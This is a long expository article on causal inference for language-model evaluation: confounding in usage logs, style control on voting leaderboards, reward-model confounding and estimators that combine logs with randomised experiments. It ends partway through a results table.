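# Causal inference about language models and interacting AI agents without randomised experiments

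## Causal questions about AI models and why some cannot be put to an experiment

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies how an outcome would change if somebody changed something that may influence it. Its classic applications are in medicine and economics, where researchers ask how a drug affects survival or how a job-training scheme affects wages. People who build and study AI systems now ask similar questions. Did a batch of training documents make a chatbot more flattering? Does the expensive model serve customers better than the cheap one? An experiment is the obvious way to find out, but researchers often can't run one because it would mean training an enormous model a second time, taking a choice away from users, or repeating a period that has already passed. They then have to reason from the available records, chance events and partial experiments.

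A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for each possible next word. The software draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and a change in a model's behaviour is a change in probabilities, which only shows up over many samples. An agent is a language model run in a loop. It chooses an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, receives the result in its next prompt, and chooses again. In a multi-agent system, several agents use one another's outputs as inputs. For example, a planner, two programmers and a reviewer might work on one piece of software.

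### Seeing, doing and imagining

Suppose a company runs a coding agent and keeps logs of its jobs. Before handing in its work, the agent sometimes runs the project's automatic tests and sometimes skips them. An associational question is about whether things tend to occur together, such as whether the jobs with tests succeeded more often than the jobs without. Anyone with the logs can answer it by counting. An interventional question is about the effect of an action, such as whether more jobs would succeed if the company made the agent run the tests every time. A counterfactual question is about how a particular past case would have turned out if something had been different. For example, if the agent skipped the tests last Tuesday and delivered a broken program, would that program have worked if the agent had run them?

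The division comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) describe it as a ladder whose three levels correspond to seeing, doing and imagining.

Interventional and counterfactual questions are easy to confuse. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) illustrates the difference with a bet that pays $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly. The player calls heads and loses. Calling heads instead of tails makes no difference to the chance of winning, so the interventional effect of the call is zero. Yet given that heads lost, calling tails on this flip would have won $10,000. Similarly, a choice that makes no difference to an AI agent's results on average may still have caused a particular run to fail.

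### Two notations

Statisticians mostly write causal questions in terms of potential outcomes, an idea that Jerzy Neyman introduced for randomised experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended to other data in 1974. The treatment, A, is the thing whose effect is in question, and the outcome, Y, is the thing it may affect. Each unit (a patient, a job, a user's request) has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, and the effect on that unit is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two ever happens, which Paul Holland in 1986 called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers therefore usually try to estimate the average effect over a population, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the average. The estimand is an exact statement of the quantity they want, including the population and the comparison.

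*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) applies the notation to AI developers' decisions. The treatment in these decisions may be a mixture of training data, a prompt template or the choice of model for a request. A router is a program that sends each request to one of several language models. The estimand for a router is E[Y(a)], the average result if every request had gone to model a.

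Holland's problem is slightly less severe for language models. Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, remark that identical twins who differed only in treatment would reveal individual effects, and call the example "unrealistic at best". Copies of a language model come closer to this ideal than human twins do. A researcher can give them the same stored prompt with and without an extra sentence and read both answers, though each answer is a single random draw. The researcher still cannot observe how one particular user would have responded to each answer without having seen the other.

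A structural causal model carries more detail than a pair of potential outcomes. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe it as a program that generates the data step by step from random noise. (It is the analyst's account of how the data arose and has nothing to do with the inside of a language model.) For a company that divides its tasks between two language models, A and B, the program might have three lines:

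1. Toss a fair coin to make the task hard or easy.
2. If the task is hard, pick model A with probability 0.8; if it is easy, pick model A with probability 0.2. Otherwise pick model B.
3. Draw success or failure, with a probability that depends on the difficulty and on the model.

An intervention is an edit to this program. Writing do(model = A) means replacing line 2 with "pick model A" and leaving the rest unchanged. In general, do(A = a) sets any treatment A to a value a from outside, whatever would normally have determined it. By contrast, finding in the logs that model A handled a task is evidence about line 1, because four in five of the tasks that reach model A are hard, compared with only half under do(model = A).

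We assume that the edit leaves line 3 unchanged. Wang and colleagues call this assumption autonomy and warn that real systems may violate it, for instance when a treatment changes how people report the outcome. A user made to use an unfamiliar model might rate every answer lower, which would change line 3.

The program also defines counterfactuals. The analyst works out which settings of the noise fit what happened, makes the edit, and reruns the program with those settings. Hardt and Recht illustrate this with a driver who has two routes. Traffic is bad everywhere on half of all days, and each route also has an accident half the time. The chance of a clear drive on route 0 is 1/4. For a driver who took route 1 and got stuck, the chance that route 0 would have been clear is 1/6, because getting stuck raises the probability of a generally bad day from 1/2 to 2/3.

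### Confounding, and what a coin toss does about it

A confounder is a common cause of treatment and outcome, which makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. In the three-line program, the confounder is difficulty. Confounding can make a harmful treatment look beneficial. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which doctors tend to prescribe a drug to patients with a symptom that only people with natural resistance to the disease develop. Of those who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet the drug lowers survival on average, since 25% would survive if everybody took it and 40% if nobody did.

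Randomisation removes the problem at its source. If a coin decides who gets the treatment, nothing about the units can have influenced the decision, so treatment carries no information about potential outcomes. Chernozhukov and colleagues state the result in one line:

E[Y | A = a] = E[Y(a) | A = a] = E[Y(a)]

For units that received treatment a, the observed outcome is their potential outcome under a, which gives the left-hand equality. Because a coin flip decided who received a, those units are a fair sample of the whole population, which gives the right-hand equality. The average outcome in each group therefore equals the average the whole population would have had under that group's treatment. This holds even if there are confounders that nobody measured or thought of. No method for observational data, where treatment was not assigned at random, can guarantee this.

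### Which experiments are affordable

Some experiments on language models are very easy to run. To learn whether an instruction such as "think step by step" raises accuracy, a researcher runs the same thousand questions with and without it. The researcher sets the treatment directly and keeps everything else identical, so only sampling noise remains, and more samples reduce it. Experiments involving people take more work to arrange but can still be simple. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes one in which two models both answer a user's prompt, and the service picks one answer at random and shows it to the user to rate. Users therefore don't have to rank long answers or whole conversations side by side.

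Experiments that require retraining a model can be prohibitively expensive. To measure the effect of adding a source of training data to a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), a developer would have to compare full training runs with and without that source, but it has carried out only one of them. Frauen and colleagues note that retraining for every candidate mixture of data is often infeasible, so developers rely on rules of thumb and small-scale trials.

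Users' own choices of model are hard to experiment on for another reason. A randomised comparison has to override those choices, and Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, observe that such experiments are costly and disruptive and therefore stay small. They note that a company can often find out easily what another model would have written, by replaying stored requests through it. The hard part is finding out how good that text would have been for the user, because a reader who likes concise prose may both choose a concise model and rate it generously.

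Experiments are also difficult to run on a live population of agents, such as thousands of agents with different owners that trade or post messages on one platform. There is no second copy of the population to serve as a control group. A change to some of the agents can affect the others through their messages, and any harm it does falls on real users.

Investigators cannot experiment on a past incident. By the time they begin, web pages have changed, the other people involved have moved on to other things and the provider may have replaced the model. Similarly, Bareinboim and colleagues argue that no conceivable experiment can show what treatment would have done for patients who died untreated. Investigators of AI incidents are somewhat better off than doctors, since they can sometimes restart an agent's recorded run from a chosen step.

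### Doing without randomisation

Without randomisation, causal inference depends on identification, which means showing that the available data, under stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for the estimand. Identification does not depend on the amount of data. Frauen and colleagues describe a developer who uses a second language model to score answers. This judge favours long answers and no unbiased human ratings exist, so collecting more scores gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

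For the average effect of a treatment, the textbook route to identification needs four assumptions.

No unmeasured confounding is the most demanding assumption. It means that among units with the same recorded characteristics X, treatment is as good as random, that is, independent of the potential outcomes. Hardt and Recht point out that data alone can neither verify nor falsify this assumption, because no record shows both potential outcomes of a unit. For routers, Frauen and colleagues leave open whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to satisfy it.

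Overlap, or positivity, means that units with each value of X had some chance of getting each treatment. If a company sends every legal question to model A, its logs contain no data on how model B handles legal questions.

Consistency means that if a unit received treatment a, its observed outcome equals its potential outcome Y(a). This requires a to be a single, well-defined treatment. The standard example of a violation is the "effect of obesity", since people can reach the same weight in very different ways. A log entry reading "model A" has the same problem if the provider updated the model twice during the period without changing its name.

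Under the no-interference assumption, one unit's treatment does not change another unit's outcome. Vaccination violates this assumption because vaccinating one person also protects the people around them. Agents that read each other's output violate it too.

Given the four assumptions, the average outcome under an intervention follows from quantities that the logs contain:

E[Y(do(a))] = Σ_x E[Y | a, x] P(x)

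Here Y(do(a)) is another notation for the potential outcome Y(a). The formula, known as the adjustment formula, takes the average outcome of treatment a within each group x and weights the groups by their share P(x) of the whole population. Overlap ensures that every E[Y | a, x] exists. No unmeasured confounding means that the members of a group who received a can represent the whole group, and consistency means that their recorded outcomes equal their potential outcomes Y(a). No interference makes Y(a) well defined, because otherwise its value would depend on other units' treatments as well as on a. A raw average differs only in that it weights the groups by P(x | a), their share among the units that received a.

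Suppose the company with two models logs 1,000 tasks for each.

| | Hard tasks | Success on hard | Easy tasks | Success on easy | Raw success | Success on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 800 | 50% | 200 | 90% | 58% | 70% |
| Model B | 200 | 40% | 800 | 85% | 76% | 62.5% |

Model B's raw success rate is 18 points higher, but model A does better on both hard and easy tasks. The company had 1,000 hard and 1,000 easy tasks, so P(x) is one half for each kind, and the formula gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70% for model A and 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 85% = 62.5% for model B. Since A leads by 10 points on hard tasks and 5 on easy ones, it would have the higher adjusted success rate on any other mix too.

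The 18-point gap combines the benefit of using model A with a larger, opposite effect from task difficulty. On the tasks that model A received, model B would have succeeded 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 85% = 49% of the time, so using A gained 9 points. Model B scored 76% on its own tasks, 27 points more than it would have scored on A's, because its own were easier. A's observed success rate minus B's is therefore 9 − 27 = −18 points. Frauen and colleagues warn against misreading this kind of gap when a router sends harder requests to a larger model.

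Such reversals are called Simpson's paradox. The best-known example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but four of the six largest departments admitted women at a higher rate than men.

The figures of 70% and 62.5% are the right answer only if difficulty is the sole common cause. Users might choose the model themselves, and those who choose A might also write clearer prompts. If clearer prompts add 7.5 points to A's result on the even mix, they account for A's entire lead, and the table would not show it.

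### The same data, different effects

That last worry is an instance of a general result that Bareinboim and colleagues call the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. They prove that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one level of the ladder is not enough to answer every question at the next level. This holds without exception for the step from seeing to doing. Whatever process generated a set of observational data, some other process would generate the same data but respond differently to an intervention.

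A small example from their chapter shows how. It concerns a treatment and recovery, but applies equally to the coding agent and its tests. Suppose the logs show four combinations, each on a quarter of the jobs. Two causal models both reproduce these logs.

| Share of jobs | Agent ran the tests | Logged result | If made to run them, causal model 1 | If made to run them, causal model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
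| 25% | yes | success | success | success |
| 25% | yes | failure | failure | failure |
| 25% | no | success | success | success |
| 25% | no | failure | failure | success |

In the logs, each combination of tests run or skipped and job success or failure makes up a quarter of the jobs, so testing is not associated with success. In causal model 1, the tests have no effect, and making the agent run them on every job would leave the success rate at 50%. In causal model 2, the agent skips the tests on the jobs they would have rescued, and making it run them on every job would raise the success rate to 75%. Both models fit the logs equally well, so a million more entries would measure the four proportions more precisely but would not show which model is correct.

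Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, a study of how well language models know population statistics, extend the theorem to say that observational data without causal assumptions do not determine the effects of interventions, and neither do causal assumptions without data. In practice, any causal conclusion from logs rests partly on an assumption from another source, such as knowledge of how the router works. In the example, someone who knew that the agent decides about the tests by a random draw could rule out causal model 2. Bareinboim and colleagues caution against reading the theorem as a proof that causal inference is impossible.

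An experiment would also separate the two accounts, by producing 50% or 75%, but it might not explain last Tuesday's failure. Suppose the company randomises and finds 50% success with tests and 50% without. The tests might never matter, or half the jobs might succeed only with the tests, because these catch a bug, and the other half only without them, because they use up the time limit. Bareinboim and colleagues give a pair of causal models with this structure that predict the same results for every observation and every experiment. They differ on what would have happened if the agent had run the tests on a job where it skipped them and failed. In one model the job would still have failed, and in the other it would certainly have succeeded.

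## Deciding what to compare and what to adjust for

The causal assumptions cannot come from the data, so an analyst has to write them down before computing anything. The first step is to define the estimand by naming a unit, a treatment, an outcome and a population. Suppose a chat service wants to know whether extended thinking, a setting that makes the model write out its reasoning before it answers, makes users happier. The unit could be one request, the treatment could be whether thinking is on or off for that request, the outcome could be whether the user approves of the answer, and the population could be all requests in October.

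Each of these choices changes the question. Thinking may help a lot with coding requests and hardly at all with small talk, so the average effect depends on the population. If the unit is a whole conversation, the user's second message depends on the first answer, so a single on-off switch no longer describes the treatment. For such cases, *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) defines the effect of a regime, a rule that governs the whole sequence of actions.

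### Confounders, mediators and common results

The next step is to draw a causal graph, with a dot for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, often a stronger one than including it, because it rules out any direct effect.

If users of the chat service choose when to switch thinking on, and do so mostly for hard problems, difficulty is again a confounder, with arrows into both treatment and outcome. The analyst should then compare requests of equal difficulty.

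Thinking also makes answers more detailed, which users like, so detail is a mediator, a variable on a path from treatment to outcome. Suppose that, at a given difficulty, users approve of 70% of detailed answers and 50% of brief ones, whether thinking is on or off, and that turning thinking on raises the share of detailed answers from 20% to 80%. Approval then rises from 54% to 66%. An analyst who compares only equally detailed answers will find the same approval rate with thinking on and off, and will wrongly conclude that thinking makes no difference to approval.

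Adjusting for a common result of two variables can create an association between them even when they are unrelated. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have vague instructions and half, independently, run into a tool outage. A task fails if, and only if, at least one of these happens, and the engineers examine only the failures. Among failed tasks with vague instructions, half met an outage. Among failed tasks with clear instructions, all of them did, because nothing else could have made them fail. Vague instructions therefore seem to protect against outages. Statisticians call a common result a collider and this error Berkson's paradox. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* that it typically arises when an analyst looks only at a selected subgroup.

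Pearl's back-door criterion turns these cases into a rule. A back-door path is any chain of arrows, pointing in either direction, that connects treatment to outcome and begins with an arrow into the treatment. Adjusting for a variable on the path blocks the path, unless the variable is a collider there. A collider blocks the path unless the analyst adjusts for it or for one of its effects. A set of variables is valid for the adjustment formula if it blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that the treatment affects.

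### Style control

Public voting sites for language models show how hard this rule can be to apply. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, the user votes for one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. The best-known site is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena. These sites use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model i a strength β_i:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

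The odds that A wins are therefore e^(β_A − β_B). Sites usually rescale the strengths so that a lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1.

In 2024 the group then running Chatbot Arena worried that long, heavily formatted answers were winning on looks. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added style terms to the model:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ_f γ_f Δ_f)

Here Δ_f is the difference between the two answers on a feature f, and γ_f is the weight of that feature. The features were length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. LMSYS divided each difference by the sum of the two values, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40. Length had a weight of 0.249, which means about 28% higher odds of winning per standard deviation, and no other feature had a weight above 0.031. After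 LMSYS controlled for these style features, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th.

When a site picks the two models at random, nothing can confound the choice of model with the vote, so the raw strengths already estimate whose answers users prefer. Answer length is a mediator in the causal graph, because it comes after the choice of model and partly results from it. LMSYS described length as a confounder, but conceded that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation".

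The adjusted strengths instead estimate which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. This is a legitimate estimand, known as a direct effect, but it requires the additional assumption that nothing unmeasured influences both style and votes. LMSYS gave a likely violation, in which explaining a solution step by step can make an answer both longer and better. The weight for length then includes part of that improvement.

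### A bias or part of a better answer

The reason to control for style is that presentation can sway people whatever the content. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Scale AI also controlled for loading time, because users tended to prefer the slower answer, perhaps taking the wait as a sign of careful thought. This control is harder to defend, because extended thinking makes a model slow, and if it also improves the answer, the adjustment removes some of that improvement from the model's score. Controlling for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th.

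Sometimes presentation is what the user wants. When Arena's *Sentiment Control* extended the method to emoji and tone, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users write prompts such as "Roast me". In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 votes from clinicians, 153 of them with reasons. The clinicians mentioned depth and detail most often, ahead of accuracy, and some praised better formatting. Style control made little difference to the ratings in that study, since the ratings with and without it had a correlation of 0.96. The effects of style also vary by task, which is why LMArena went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model for search-based answers in August 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

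The most detailed evidence comes from Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes across 116 models. The table gives the change in the odds of winning associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature, after adjusting for which models wrote the answers. The last column uses the 127,092 votes with complete measurements.

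| Feature | Entered alone | With other formatting features | With length and language features as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Most of the figures shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together, and the regression divides their shared association among them. Length itself was associated with 8.3% higher odds, and varied vocabulary, which is almost unrelated to length, was associated with 16.8% higher odds.

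The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. On the live leaderboard in July 2026, the site's own style control lifted GPT-5.3 from 47th to first.

To see whether adjusting for formatting brings the ranking closer to ability, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw and adjusted rankings with seven capability benchmarks. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less with all seven than the raw ranking did, and slightly more with four rankings from LMArena. None of these differences was statistically decisive.

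Style control removes a bias if formatting sways voters independently of content, but it removes real differences in quality if stronger models also organise their answers more clearly. We cannot tell from the votes which is happening, because in both cases highly rated models would tend to format more, as they do (the correlation is 0.60), and heavy formatters would fall in the ratings after adjustment.

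Bold text went with 15.8% higher odds in single-turn conversations but only 3.1% higher odds in longer ones. Users decide whether to continue partly because of the answers they have already received, so this comparison splits the votes by something that the answers themselves influence. The difference therefore may not mean that voters who had seen more of the models cared less about appearance.

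Zilinskas and colleagues therefore want sites to show identical content with randomly varied formatting, and to publish both rankings in the meantime. The experiment would measure how much formatting affects votes. Whether a clear layout should count in a model's favour would still depend on the purpose of the ranking.

### Users who write the prompts they judge

Developers also train on such votes. They fit a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the prompt and the two answers together as the treatment and the user's choice as the outcome. Picking the answering models at random no longer prevents confounding, because users choose part of the treatment when they write their prompts. In their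 example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. A reward model trained on those votes may misjudge what a layperson with the same question would prefer.

The paper starts from consistency, no unmeasured confounding and overlap. For text, the last of these is hopeless if taken literally, since almost no combination of a prompt and two answers ever occurs twice. The paper replaces it with two assumptions about features of the text:

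- Latent sufficiency means that the text affects the user's choice only through a limited set of features, such as topic, correctness and length.
- Latent positivity means that every combination of those features has some chance of occurring.

A reward model can then score a new answer using earlier ones with the same features. But latent positivity often nearly fails. For example, complete answers are rarely concise. If users' aims influence both their prompts and their choices, the analyst also has to adjust for those aims, and every combination of features must be possible within each group of users.

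To see how much this matters, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a public dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness, mostly on requests for assistance, and others judged harmlessness, mostly on attempts to elicit harmful behaviour. An augmented version adds synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as a helpfulness judgement on a harmful request. They varied the share of training examples in which the type of prompt matched the rater's aim, and gave the reward models that aim as an input.

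When half the training examples were matched, which removes the confounding, a standard reward model predicted 60.0% of choices correctly on mismatched test cases. When all of them were matched, its accuracy on mismatched cases fell to 54.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy on matched cases rose from 60.9% to 64.1%, so a developer who tested only on data like the training data would have seen an improvement.

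A more elaborate reward model, trained to discard information that reveals the rater's aim, did better than the standard model on mismatched cases when 90% of the training examples matched (58.9% against 55.9%). When all of them matched, it scored 53.5%, no better than the standard model. Its design could not make up for combinations absent from the data. Real logs are even harder to work with, because they seldom record what a user was trying to achieve.

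### What "the effect of tone" can mean

Features of text rarely meet the consistency assumption, because changing one almost always changes others. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (2026) gives the example of a writing tool that makes a message more formal but may also alter its punctuation, emotional intensity and conversational style.

Suppose friendly answers are on average 100 words longer than neutral ones, and users add 3 points to their rating for friendliness and 2 for every extra 100 words. Friendly answers then score 5 points higher on average, including the effect of their extra length. *Text-Transport* (2023) calls this difference the natural effect and prefers it when two features nearly always come together. For instance, optimism usually comes with positive emotion, and it is hard to say what the effect of optimism without the emotion would mean.

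Friendliness adds only 3 points when everything else in the text stays the same. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) defines this isolated effect as an average over all possible variations of the rest of the text. Estimating it requires a good description of the rest of the text, and omitting any relevant feature can bias the result.

A third option is to define the treatment as an edit. If the instruction "rewrite this in a friendlier tone" adds 50 words, its effect is 4 points. *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* (2024) favours treatments of this kind because a user can apply them to any text, which makes overlap much easier to satisfy. The effect of the edit is also the relevant number for a developer deciding whether to add such an instruction.

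Writers and readers may disagree about a text's tone. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) centres on this distinction between what the writer intends and what the reader perceives. For example, a model instructed to be friendly may produce an answer that its reader finds fawning. An analyst who defines the treatment by the instructions would then be studying something different from one who defines it by readers' descriptions.

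### Asking a language model for the graph

Drawing the arrows in a causal diagram takes knowledge of the subject, and language models have been trained on a great deal of text about most subjects. Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, tested them on the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs that began in the 1960s. Among the men on placebo, mortality was 13.1 percentage points lower for those who took their pills regularly. The placebo is very unlikely to have prevented those deaths, so most of the gap must be confounding. In 1980 the trial's researchers adjusted for other variables but reduced the gap only to 9.4 points. Later analysts chose better variables, used better methods and reduced it to 2.5.

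Huntington-Klein and Murray asked GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet which of 172 candidate variables were confounders. With one style of question, Claude accepted 80–86% of the variables that experts had chosen but also 65–74% of those they had rejected. Reordering the multiple-choice options changed GPT-4o's classification of 65.7% of the variables.

CausalPitfalls, a benchmark by Du and colleagues, gave ten models simulated data with a known causal structure. The best model, o4-mini, earned 43% of the available points when it could write and run code. When it answered directly, it earned 61% on questions with the most hints, which might name the confounder, and 18% on questions with none. Subject knowledge could also mislead the models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged a drink beneficial when it was called "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was called "UltraSugar", whatever the data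 showed.

*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (August 2026) had 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) judge every ordered pair of variables in six published graphs. The models still did worse on larger graphs, and they were overconfident. High overall accuracy can hide poor performance, because most pairs have no arrow between them and a model can be right about nearly all of those while missing the arrows that exist. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so current models may score higher.

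Some researchers now divide the job into steps. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026), a study of hospital care, notes that single prompts had been accurate only for graphs of up to five variables. Its prompts to GPT-5-mini follow a procedure that starts with just the treatment and the outcome and adds variables until adjustment is possible.

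*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) points out that an ordinary graph algorithm can choose the adjustment set from a finished graph, so this step needs no language model. The algorithm takes the arrows as given, though, so a wrong arrow can lead to a wrong adjustment set. Engineers can sometimes check an arrow in an AI system directly. A router's source code, for example, shows which features of a request the router uses, but no such record exists of why a user chose one model over another.

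## Comparing models from usage logs when users chose the model

A user's reasons for choosing a model often affect how they judge its answers, so the model's average rating depends on both who uses it and how well it writes.

Suppose model A answers concisely 80% of the time and model B 30%. Half the users score concise answers 0.9 and long ones 0.4, and all of them choose A. The other half score concise answers 0.5 and long ones 0.6, and all of them choose B. The table gives the average score that each group would give each model.

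| | Model A | Model B | Model they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who prefer concise answers | 0.80 | 0.55 | A |
| Users who prefer long answers | 0.52 | 0.57 | B |
| All users | 0.66 | 0.56 | |

The log contains only the averages among users who chose each model, 0.80 for A and 0.57 for B, a gap of 0.23. If everyone used the same model, the average would be 0.66 with A and 0.56 with B, so the true gap is 0.10. An analyst can't adjust for taste, because the log doesn't record it. Even if it did, overlap would fail because neither group ever tried the other model.

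Each group here chose the model that suits it, and the average score across the log is 0.685. Moving everyone to A would lower that to 0.66, even though A has the higher true average.

### A graph with a hidden user

Jin and Syrgkanis describe this situation with five variables:

- X is the context, meaning the request and everything else the model receives.
- U is the user's hidden state, such as taste or skill.
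- A is the chosen model.
- M is the output that the model writes.
- Y is the score, between 0 and 1.

The context and the hidden state U influence which model A the user chooses. The output depends only on the context, the model and chance. The score Y depends on the context, the output and U. U therefore opens a back-door path from A to Y, which the analyst cannot block by adjusting for U because U is hidden. In coding assistance, for example, a developer's familiarity with a project may affect both which assistant they use and whether its patch works.

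The graph has no arrow from U to M, because the model responds to its input and not to the person behind it. It also has no direct arrow from A to Y, because users are supposed to score the text regardless of its source. A site that displays the model's name may violate this second assumption, since some users will rate the same text higher if it comes from a famous model.

### Separating the writing from the scoring

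The effect of choosing a model has two parts, namely what the model would write and how good that text would be for users. Jin and Syrgkanis use different data for each:

- The observational log (OBS) is large, but its users chose their own models.
- The randomised experiment (EXP) is small. A random draw picks the model, and users score the result.
- The simulator (SIM) runs any candidate model on stored requests and collects fresh outputs. It is the real model, and it simulates only the counterfactual choice.

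They want two quantities. The first, q(x, a), is the average score that model a would earn on context x. The second, μ(a), averages q(x, a) over all contexts and corresponds to the bottom row of the table above. Five assumptions connect these quantities to the data:

- A1: In the experiment, the choice of model is independent of users' hidden traits.
- A2: The simulator produces each output with the same probability as the model would in service, and only outputs that could also have occurred in the experiment. The stored context must therefore include any retrieved documents or tool results that the model would have seen.
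- A3: A user with given traits would score a given output to a given request in the same way in the log, in the experiment and after the company had set the model for everyone.
- A4: Once the context and the model are fixed, users' hidden traits have no bearing on the output.
- A5: The requests in the experiment come from the same population as the requests the company cares about.

Let r*(x, m) = E[Y | X = x, M = m, EXP] be the average score in the experiment for output m in context x. The theorem is:

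q(x, a) = E_{M ~ p_sim(·|x,a)} [r*(x, M)]

The formula is equivalent to running model a on the request many times, giving each output the average score that randomised users gave such an output, and taking the mean. The proof has four steps.

1. By A1, the model in the experiment carries no information about the user's hidden traits, given the context. By A4, the output adds none once the model is known. The model and output together are therefore independent of U given X. The people who scored output m in the experiment are a fair sample of everyone who makes request x, so r*(x, m) is the average score that this whole group would give.
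2. By A3, each kind of user would score m the same way if the company set the model. Setting the model doesn't change who makes the request, and by A4 the output still carries no information about them. So r*(x, m) is also the average score of output m under do(A = a).
3. By A2, the simulator produces outputs with the probabilities that they would have under do(A = a). Averaging r* over its outputs gives q(x, a).
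4. By A5, averaging q(x, a) over the requests in the experiment gives μ(a). Without A5 the theorem still gives q(x, a), but the analyst has to reweight the contexts to match the target population.

In the worked example, randomisation gives concise answers to both kinds of user equally often. Concise answers then score (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7 on average, and long answers score (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5. Replaying model A gives 80% concise answers, so its value is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. Replaying model B gives 30%, so its value is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.56.

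Averaging each model's randomised scores would also estimate these values correctly, without any replay, but it wastes information when the experiment is small. With 20 models and 20 ratings, each model has one rating on average. The theorem attaches scores to outputs instead of models, so a user's reaction to a concise answer from B also helps estimate the value of A.

### What the log contributes

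The log appears nowhere in the formula. It is not needed for identification, however large it is, and serves only to reduce estimation error.

The log can't replace the experiment, even though it also records how users scored particular outputs. In the example, about 73% of the concise answers in the log went to users who like them, so their average logged score is 0.79 rather than 0.70. Long answers likewise average 0.56 rather than 0.50. Scoring the replayed outputs with these figures gives 0.74 for A and 0.63 for B. The gap shrinks from 0.23 to 0.12, which is much closer to the truth, but both models' scores are still too high.

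In practice almost no text occurs twice, so the analyst has to fit a reward model that predicts r* from features of the request and output. Twenty randomised scores are very few for fitting such a model, and a log with thousands of scores may help even though it is biased. Jin and Syrgkanis compare six families of estimators that use the log to different degrees.

| Family | How it fits the reward model |
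|---|---|
| EXP-Only | Uses randomised scores alone, so it avoids confounding but is noisy when there are few of them |
| OBS-Only | Uses logged scores alone, so it is stable but inherits their bias |
| Representation-EXP | Learns a compact description of the text from extra labels in the log, then fits randomised scores to that description |
| Grounded | Fits a first version to the log, then uses the experiment to estimate and subtract its error |
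| CVCI (cross-validated causal inference) | Fits both datasets together, with a weight λ on the log and 1 − λ on the experiment |
| CVCI-Residual | Fits a first version to the log, then fits what is left over to both datasets together |

CVCI chooses λ by checking predictions against randomised scores that it held back. If the log is misleading, λ should fall towards zero.

With the best possible correction, Grounded would never do worse than OBS-Only. But Grounded estimates its correction from the experiment, and a noisy correction can add more error than it removes.

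### Two benchmarks built by resampling

Jin and Syrgkanis tested the families on summarisation and coding. They constructed both the logs and the experiments by resampling a stored pool of real model outputs. No real user chose a model or took part in an experiment. In the logs, a formula picked the model partly according to the type of user, whereas in the experiments every model was equally likely to be picked.

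For summarisation, 20 systems each summarised 48 news articles, and a language model graded every summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. Four artificial types of user weighted these grades differently. Each estimator then recommended a system for articles it had not seen. An estimator's regret is the average gap between the best available score for an article and the recommended system's score. The table gives the mean regret over 30 runs for five of the families.

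| Randomised labels | Log entries | EXP-Only | OBS-Only | Representation-EXP | Grounded | CVCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 | 0.0330 | 0.0200 | 0.0128 |
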